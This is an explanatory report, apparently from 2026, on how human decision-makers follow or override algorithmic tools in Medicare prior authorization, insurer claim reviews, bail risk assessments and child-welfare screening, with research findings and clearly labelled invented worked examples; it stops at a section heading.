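Hospitals in Washington State reported waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions that CMS expects within three, according to DHInsights' *WISeR under fire in Congress amid reports of delays in Washington state* (2026). The figures come from the state's hospital association and were cited in a report by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot. CMS's own records support the general complaint, with one status report mentioning a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

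CMS noticed some of this. Between January and March it sent letters to four of the six contractors, and EFF published the letters in October. Hanson reports that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. She also reports that CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that its pattern of refusals raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. A doctor who gets a blank refusal doesn't know what reason to address when resubmitting, which makes resubmission a weaker check.

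Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a late start and said these problems had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS was supervising its contractors, but they don't establish that anyone lost treatment they needed.

The best evidence on treatment so far is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA on 26 October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, visits for steroid injections fell 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other treatments fell 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may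 come from doctors who stopped offering the treatments, or from patients still waiting for an answer in June.

Reducing treatment may not save much money either. Skin substitutes made up 83% of 2024 spending on the treatments the pilot covers, mainly because their price had risen sharply. Medicare capped that price nationwide on the day the pilot began, and KFF expects the cap to save far more than the reviews will.

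In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a new rule. This allowed Congress to consider a resolution to repeal the pilot, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up (Medical Economics, *Doctors cheer payment bill as Senate keeps AI prior auths in Medicare*, 2026). In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would ban funding for the pilot. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that leaves the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026.

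### Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Private insurers had already faced accusations that their human reviewers were only a formality. Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the treatment did not match its list of accepted diagnoses. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. They said the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

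Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that nobody loses care, since the review happens after treatment. It also said that PxDx only matches codes and is not AI. That is probably right, because a list of codes doesn't learn or predict anything. But it doesn't make the doctors' review any more thorough, and patients may still have to pay the bill when Cigna refuses a claim. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had refused their claims without the individual review the law required.

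UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of the resulting refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to planning care and that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead and dismissed the rest, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

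STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimate. If so, staff were formally allowed to override the tool but would have missed their targets if they did so often. Such a target would be a clearer cause of deference than anything in the psychology experiments.

In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company said the report misrepresented its practices. The refusal rate rose while the insurer was automating more of its reviews, which is suspicious, but the timing doesn't prove that software, or nH Predict in particular, caused the increase.

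### Refusals that nobody appeals

The lawsuit's figure of more than 90% comes from appeals. The families allege that patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. A company could use the same sort of data to claim that almost all of its refusals stand. Both calculations can be badly wrong, as an invented insurer with 1,000 refusals shows:

| Invented example | Refusals | Patient appeals | Patient wins |
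|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 300 | 45 | 45 |
| Refusal was right | 700 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |

The insurer could report that only 4.5% of its refusals were overturned, while a critic could report that patients won 56% of their appeals. The true error rate is 30%, and 255 of the 300 wrong refusals are never discovered. The critic's figure is too high because patients with a good case are more likely to appeal. Most of those patients still don't appeal, which makes the insurer's figure too low.

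Real appeal figures also leave the share of wrong refusals very uncertain. Insurers' filings for 2023 show that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorization refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and won at least partly in about 82% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed, at least partly, about 10% of all refusals and upheld about 2% on appeal. Nobody appealed the other 88%, so even if every appeal ended correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10% to 98%.

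People have practical reasons for not appealing. The Medicare Rights Center says that nearly a third of the calls to its helpline are about refusals, and that some callers don't know how to start an appeal while others can't wait for an answer. Winning also takes time. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State who could not walk because of back pain. WISeR's contractor refused his injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four weeks.

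Appeals are an even weaker check in WISeR than in private plans, because nobody can appeal a refused request. Before the doctor or the patient can appeal, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, give the treatment anyway, and submit a claim that Medicare will deny. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the contractor keeps its payment.

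## Do judges follow bail recommendations?

Judges are free to ignore the risk scores they see at bail hearings, and they often do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes several recent studies in which judges frequently overrode the recommendations. These overrides can help or harm, depending partly on how good the recommendations are.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

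The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, and six facts about past convictions, sentences and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or gender, and it doesn't require an interview. Each fact can add points to one or more of three totals, which predict a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest.

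In an invented example, police arrest a 23-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Invented defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
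| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Aged 23 or over | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | Score of 4 out of 6 | Score of 4 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The PSA produces only the scores and the flag, which appears at 4 points. Each court system draws up its own table to turn them into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the table used in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or higher, or if the case involved a violence flag, certain serious violent charges or an extradition. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, which means the defendant promises to return and pays nothing up front.

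The shoplifter would therefore get a recommendation for a signature bond. If he were 22, he would have two more points for risk of a new arrest, which would raise that score to 5 and change the recommendation to cash bail. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* recommends release with intensive supervision at either age. A judge who rejects a recommendation may accept the scores and disagree only with the cutoffs local officials chose.

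The scores can also be poor predictors. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), which tested the PSA in South Dakota, found that the score for missed court dates predicted them poorly and the score for new arrests predicted those only fairly well. Both scores predicted better for white people than for Native American people.

### The Dane County trial

The most direct evidence on how a bail score changes decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the commissioner, the official who holds bail hearings there, a printout of the PSA scores, the recommendation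 and the criminal history behind them. In odd-numbered cases, nobody at the hearing got a printout.

The commissioner chose between a signature bond and cash bail. Wisconsin law makes holding someone without bail so burdensome that the researchers found no case where anyone had tried it, but a high cash bail can also keep a person in jail.

Each hearing took three to seven minutes. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer could tell him about the defendant's job, home and family. When there was a printout, he often asked lawyers who disagreed with its recommendation to explain why. If a hearing was about to end without any mention of the printout, the staff member who had prepared it often brought it up.

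One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

In the first year, the printout made him more lenient with defendants who had low scores and stricter with those who had high ones:

| Score for a new arrest | Signature bonds without the printout | Signature bonds with the printout | Change in percentage points |
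|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% | +5.8 |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% | +7.7 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% | −7.2 |
| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% | −10.3 |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% | −16.3 |

The two shifts cancelled out. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, counted each defendant's first case from that year. Signature bonds went to 705 of the 943 defendants without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one. The printout changed who got cash bail, but almost the same number of people got it, so a county that adopted the PSA to reduce its use of bail would not have achieved that aim.

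In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai and colleagues report that decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of these cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, give or take 4. Even without seeing it, the commissioner made the recommended decision about two-thirds of the time, so most of his agreement wasn't deference.

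When he departed from the recommendation, he was usually more lenient. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *PSA Visualizations* (2021) covers about 8,000 assessments but does not separate the cases in which the commissioner saw the recommendation. The table recommended a signature bond in 57% of them, and commissioners ordered one in 71%. It recommended bail of more than $2,500 in 2,327 cases, but commissioners set bail that high in only 495. They must therefore have ordered a lower amount or none in at least 79% of those 2,327 cases.

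The changes in bail decisions had no measurable effect on what defendants did next. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the full trial, new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with a printout and 27% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates didn't differ significantly either. In the first-year data, 282 of the 948 defendants with a printout missed one, compared with 276 of the 943 without. Violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly.

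Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail seldom changes what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would act the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

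A 5.6-point rise in agreement means about 56 changed decisions per 1,000 cases. If 5% of those defendants would respond to bail, the printout could have changed the behaviour of about three people per 1,000, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The trial's failure to find an effect on crime is therefore weak evidence about courts where the judge's decision matters more, such as those that can hold people without bail.

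### Was the commissioner better than the score?

Imai and colleagues used the 1,891 first-year cases, about 40% of those in the trial, to compare three ways of deciding: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation followed automatically. They counted it as an error to set cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who went on to commit one.

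Random assignment made it possible to compare the commissioner's decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), despite the selective labels problem (no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released). The PSA did not significantly change his share of wrong decisions.

Judging the PSA alone is harder, because nobody in the trial followed it automatically. But the PSA and the commissioner make the same errors when they agree, so comparing them requires only the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 invented cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond. Suppose also that, according to court records, 140 of these defendants committed no new crime and 60 did. Following the PSA in these cases would have avoided 60 errors but added 140, for a net increase of 80.

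Suppose that in another 50 cases, the commissioner set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on one. In these cases, the PSA makes 50 fewer errors than the commissioner if all the defendants would have behaved well, and 50 more if none would have. Overall, the PSA makes between 30 and 130 more errors than the commissioner, so the commissioner does better however those defendants would have behaved.

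In the real data, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions, while the difference in missed crimes was generally not significant. The commissioner clearly did better overall if needless cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better.

Part of the PSA's disadvantage comes from the county's table. A table that often recommends cash bail will produce many needless bail decisions, even if the scores rank defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to look for a better rule for recommending bail, but the data were too noisy to support a change.

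Imai and colleagues also estimated when the commissioner should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores on the other two scales, which would have reduced wrong decisions by about one percentage point. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the commissioner. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so newer models might do better or worse.

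The main limit of all these analyses is that they depend on so few decision-makers. More cases make the estimate of the printout's effect on Hanson more precise, but they can't show how another official would react. Hanson also paid little attention to the recommendation, because he doubted that the county's table was based on evidence. He looked first at the score for missed court dates and the record behind it. The trial may therefore reveal more about the effect of giving a commissioner a well-organised criminal record than about the effect of giving him a recommendation he takes seriously.

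He also believed he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the PSA influenced some decisions in the comparison group, so the trial understates its effect.

### Large gains in theory, small ones in Kentucky

Much of the hope for bail algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a model on past cases. Because the records could not show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used differences between judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can see how those people behave. Kleinberg and colleagues had the model choose whom to jail among the defendants lenient judges had released, then compared the results with those of stricter judges who had jailed the same share.

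In their simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. A court might achieve these gains if it always followed the model, which is more complex than the PSA. If judges sometimes override the model, the court should expect smaller gains, unless they choose their overrides well.

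A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions but left the final say to judges. Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. Over time, judges gradually returned to their old habits.

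*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool and later relied on it less. A court that evaluates a new tool after six months could therefore overestimate its lasting effect.

The economist Alex Albright used the same change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). If decisions changed just below the cut-off but stayed the same just above it, the recommendation was probably the cause, because judges were getting the same information from the scores as before.

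Recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. The same fear of blame can make child-welfare workers act on high scores, but here it encouraged judges to be lenient.

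The recommendations also widened a racial gap. Among defendants with identical risk scores, the difference between white and Black defendants in how often they got lenient bail grew, which Albright traces to differences in how closely judges followed the advice. This could happen even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose that two invented judges each gave lenient bail to half of their low-risk defendants, and that a new recommendation calls for it in every such case:

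| Invented example | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, who often follows the advice | 80 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| Judge B, who ignores it | 20 | 80 | 50% | 50% |

Before the change, half the defendants in each racial group got lenient bail. Afterwards, 82% of white defendants and 58% of Black defendants did. Nobody became harsher towards Black defendants, but most of the benefit went to white defendants. Judges can also widen the gap by overriding lenient advice more often when the defendant is Black.

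Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. This result is compatible with Albright's, because Albright measured the type of bail and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. Its data are bail decisions from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

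*Man and machine* covers 62 judges, so the better group had only about six people. That is enough to suggest that judges can override the algorithm well, but too few to establish what makes a judge good at it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

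These results may be compatible with those from Dane County, even though the commissioner there made fewer needless bail decisions than the PSA would have. Hanson may be as good as the best judges in the other city, or Dane County's table may have been a poor one. A judge's overrides can look more skilful when the recommendations are worse.

The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of the judges followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations, while 22% followed more than 70%. Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also helped predict how often they followed the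 advice, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

Anwar and colleagues found no gap in new crimes between the defendants of lenient and strict judges. This is surprising because, if 15% of released defendants commit a new crime, releasing 20 of 100 defendants would lead to three new crimes and releasing 60 would lead to nine. The extra people released may have been unusually low-risk, or time in jail may have made some of those detained more likely to offend later.

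Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the advice more often, courts could release more people without affecting public safety. This conclusion assumes that the two groups of judges see similar defendants. A judge's area helps to predict how often they follow the tool, so a comparison that ignored differences between areas could mislead. The report is good evidence that courts could safely release more people, but a trial that randomly varied how much judges followed the advice would provide stronger evidence.

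### Is deference the main risk?

Judges often depart from the recommendations of bail algorithms. The Dane County commissioner rejected almost a third of them, Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their earlier practices, and many of the judges in the RAND report rejected most recommendations to release. Critics often worry that judges will simply do what the tool recommends, but the evidence doesn't support treating this as the main risk.

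Judges defer in some circumstances. Associated Press (2019) describes another Dane County commissioner, Brian Asmus, deciding on a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA. That seems a reasonable use of a score, if the score is accurate.

Elections can also make judges defer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the election, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. The tool was no more accurate before the vote than at other times, so the timing suggests that these judges wanted protection from criticism.

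Selective overriding is at least as serious a problem, because it can cancel the savings that led a county to adopt the tool. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants a year. If judges follow 40% of those recommendations instead of 70%, another 300 people will have to pay bail or stay in jail. If half of them can't pay and wait 20 days each, the county pays for 3,000 extra jail days and still pays the staff who prepare the scores.

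Judges' overrides mostly spared people cash bail in Dane County, but in the RAND report they kept people in jail whom the tool recommended releasing. Telling all judges to follow their tool more often would therefore have opposite effects in the two places. Before giving that advice, a court would need to know whether its table is harsher or more lenient than its judges, and which is wrong when they disagree.

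Defenders of judicial discretion reply that judges know things the score leaves out, such as the defendant's job and the police officer's account of the incident. The better judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues show that such knowledge can improve decisions. The weaker judges also had extra information, but the out-of-state addresses seem to have misled them. Judges seldom learn which of their overrides were mistakes, so they may not know which group they belong to.

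A judge may also override a recommendation because of different values. The PSA adds points for being 22 or younger because young defendants are more likely to be arrested again, but a judge may think that youth is a reason for mercy. If judges in Virginia had strictly followed the sentencing tool, young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older defendants. A judge who departed from the tool to avoid this might do worse on a test of predictive accuracy without having made a mistake.

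Some of the newest research questions whether courts should rank defendants by risk at all. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to develop scores that account for how a defendant would behave under each possible decision. Cash bail does nothing for a high-risk defendant who would miss court with or without it, while a text reminder might help someone who forgets the date. If the Dane County estimate is right and bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in 20, judges need to know which one, and an ordinary risk score can't identify that person.

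## Do child-welfare workers follow risk scores?

For more than two years, call screeners in Allegheny County saw some wrong risk scores because of a software fault. They didn't know about the fault, so their decisions are some of the best evidence on whether child-welfare workers defer to a tool when it is wrong.

### From a phone call to a score

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners take 25 to 35 minutes on average to answer a call and write it up for a supervisor. They can also look up the family in ClientView, which displays the county's records on every child and adult connected to the report. After they submit the details, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) produces its score. It uses demographic data and records of child-welfare cases, public benefits, mental health and addiction treatment, and contact with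 the justice system.

Most of the evidence comes from the tool's first version, which used two statistical models trained on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. For each child in a report, one model estimated the chance of being placed in foster care and the other the chance of being reported again. For each model, the software ranked children by predicted risk and divided them into twenty equal groups, scored from 1 to 20. Screeners saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report.

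The software showed screeners the highest of a family's scores. If, for example, an older child scored 17 for foster care and 15 for a new report, and a younger child scored 12 and 19, the screener saw a 19. As a result, the average score shown was about 13, rather than the 10 or 11 one might expect on a scale from 1 to 20.

If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the software also labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The invented family would not get this label, despite its score of 19, because neither child scored above 17 for foster care. A supervisor could still approve closing a report with this label.

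The risk score matters only where the law lets the county choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report classed as abuse, so screeners have discretion mainly over reports of suspected neglect and other concerns short of abuse.

### Two years of wrong scores

The fault affected the live database queries that supplied the models with information. Some queries returned zero when the true figure was higher, so a parent with several earlier child-welfare cases could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were therefore too low. The county did not fix the fault until February 2019, but ClientView showed the correct records throughout.

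In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether screeners deferred to the scores. Researchers can't run this experiment on purpose, because no agency could ethically give its staff false scores about children who might be in danger. The team recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the 19 months before the agency introduced the tool.

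Suppose that two reports both show a 13, but one of them should show an 18. A screener who relied only on the number would investigate both kinds of report equally often. Allegheny's screeners did not:

| Reports that showed a score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases that the county accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
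| Score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners investigated nearly 60 of every 100 reports in the first row, and about 30 of the families received services. In the second row, they investigated about 30 of every 100, and only four or five families received services. By investigating more reports, screeners were therefore finding more families that needed help.

Screeners also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest scores on screen. They and their supervisors investigated 66% of the reports labelled as mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of a wrong score.

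Screeners do appear to have taken the AFST into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle, but the mix of reports changed. Of the reports that would get the mandatory label on the corrected scores, they investigated 58% before and 71% after.

### Did screeners notice the mistakes?

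Screeners may have judged the family on the evidence in front of them rather than spotting and correcting the wrong scores. A score was most likely to be too low when the family had a long history, because the software then had more records to lose. A screener who read that history in ClientView might have ordered an investigation without suspecting that the score was wrong.

The same researchers addressed this problem in the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that a family's other characteristics partly predicted the size of the error, so the error was not random. They then compared reports with the same corrected score and adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener.

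When the tool displayed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for a correctly scored report with the same calculated risk. The odds that an investigated family would be accepted for services, or have a closed case reopened, were nearly three times as high. These families seem to have been in more trouble than even the corrected score indicated, and screeners noticed. This is good evidence that screeners did not miss serious cases just because the tool rated them low-risk.

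The evidence on needless investigations is less reassuring. Reports wrongly labelled mandatory had roughly two and a half times the odds of being investigated as similar reports, but the odds that the investigation led to services or a reopened case were less than a third as high. Staff deferring to the label would produce this pattern. However, there were only 41 such reports, and the difference in investigations did not meet the strict standard of proof the researchers had set in advance.

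The label also can't explain the whole change, because reports that should have had it were investigated at the same high rate even when the fault had removed it. Many of those reports still showed a fairly high score, which may have been enough to warn screeners. Screeners may also have learned from using the tool to pay more attention to a family's history.

### What helped screeners catch errors

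De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and identified several conditions that probably helped. The most important was that screeners kept their access to the call and the original records. The software had lost part of a family's history, but a screener could find it in ClientView. If the county had replaced the records with the score to save time, the same fault could have led screeners to close many serious cases.

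A half-hour call also gave screeners time to open a file, which a five-minute bail hearing may not allow. They had the authority to disagree with the score, although for the highest scores they also needed a supervisor's agreement.

The AFST showed screeners a number without the facts behind it, and it is less clear whether this helped. A list of those facts might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen "no previous cases" beside a family with several. But screeners might also have relied on the list instead of opening the records, in which case they would have missed more.

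Another possible condition was experience. Many of the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and screeners who have always had a score might not develop that skill. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided 76 screeners into 11 senior staff who had worked regularly both before and after the tool's launch, 16 junior staff who had started after it, and 49 temporary workers.

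Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' decisions did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Going from a score of 1 to a score of 20 added about 15 percentage points for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one. Senior screeners investigated more reports overall, with a gap of about 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and 4 at the top.

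However, junior screeners handled the fault no worse than more senior ones. The table excludes reports with the mandatory label. It compares reports whose displayed score was too low with correctly scored reports that displayed the same score.

| Screeners | Extra chance of an investigation when the score was too low |
|---|---|
| Senior | 13.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 14.8 percentage points |
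| Temporary | 14.0 percentage points |

So workers do not seem to need years of practice without the tool, at least for this kind of error. This should somewhat reassure an agency with high staff turnover, but the newer staff worked alongside experienced colleagues and under supervisors who reviewed their recommendations. An office where everyone had started after the tool's launch might do worse.

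Screeners had more trouble catching scores that were too high. They investigated these reports only about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored reports that showed the same number. One possible explanation is that screeners can easily notice missing history once they open the file, but nothing in the file shows that a family is safer than its score suggests. Screeners may also prefer an unnecessary visit to the risk of leaving a child in danger. And some of these scores may not have been wrong at the time, because the county sometimes learned only later who was responsible for the alleged harm, which changed the recalculated score.

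Cheng and Chouldechova measured how closely decisions followed the score, not whether the decisions were good. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave the more complicated cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap between senior and junior screeners.

### Scores in the morning, none in the afternoon

A second natural experiment comes from a large county in the western United States, where teams led by a supervisor met twice a day to screen reports. From December 2021 the supervisor could see a risk score in the morning session but, because of a technical limit, not in the afternoon. If the reports were similar in both sessions, any difference in decisions should be due to the score.

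Haim and Vaithianathan analysed this arrangement in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (draft, January 2026). Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST. Their data contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, counting each child in each report separately. They conclude that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the remaining ones to a gentler assessment that makes no formal finding of abuse. They found no such effect for higher-risk reports and say the effects faded with time.

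The draft is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. Its main estimates, based on 6,845 observations, compare cases in which supervisors used the score with cases in which they didn't. Supervisors could choose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool was introduced. But Haim and Vaithianathan later explain that they couldn't use this design because timestamps were unreliable, so they couldn't tell which reports from before the launch belonged to which session.

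After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average predicted risk was the same. The score was supposed to reduce investigations, so the raw gap is the opposite of the intended effect. Different mixes of cases probably explain some of the gap, since teachers, police officers and doctors tend to call at different times of day.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In the most thorough version of the main analysis, using the score reduced the chance of an investigation by about 9 percentage points for low-risk cases. Another analysis, of 22,792 observations, compares cases only by whether the score was available. When it was, the chance of an investigation fell by about 4 points for low-risk cases and rose by about 5 for high-risk ones, although the draft's summary reports no effect for higher-risk cases.

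In both analyses, teams appear to have changed some decisions and left most alone, which is believable. The claim that the effects faded is less certain, because the draft gives no month-by-month estimates. If they did fade, teams may have stopped taking the score seriously, or they may have learned from it and begun to make similar decisions without it. The fading would also resemble what happened in Kentucky, where judges gradually returned to their old habits. Haim and Vaithianathan, by contrast, report that supervisors used the score more over time.

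The display also gave each range of scores a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. The county attached no instructions to the colours. But teams were more likely to order a formal investigation of a family just inside the red range than of one just below it in orange, although the two had almost the same predicted risk. Most of the other colour boundaries made no difference. Staff may have read red as a recommendation to investigate, although nobody had intended it as one.

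### What the teams said to each other

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of screening teams' discussions, because the reasons a team set a score aside can't be learned from records of its decisions. Douglas County, Colorado, had randomly assigned some of its screening teams to see a risk score and agreed to film the meetings. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports.

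The study found only two instances in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away by pointing out that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or had no information about its present situation.

Both criticisms have some merit. The model relied on historical records, while the team had a fresh account of what had happened to the child. The scores also separated families less sharply than they might appear to. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years. Those with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance, so about two out of three of them would not enter foster care in that time.

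A team that accepts the score when it matches the team's own judgement and finds a reason to dismiss it when it doesn't will make the same decisions as before, with more confidence. The tool can correct a mistake only if the team sometimes follows a score it disagrees with. Eiermann and colleagues argue that this selective use limits how much such a tool can change decisions, even where staff don't object to it in principle. They saw no sign of principled objections in Douglas County.

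The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when teams were still getting used to it. Workers also knew they were being filmed, which might have led them to discuss cases more carefully than usual. The transcripts don't show how often teams were right to dismiss a score, because that depends on what later happened to the children.

### Pressure to use the tool and pressure to agree

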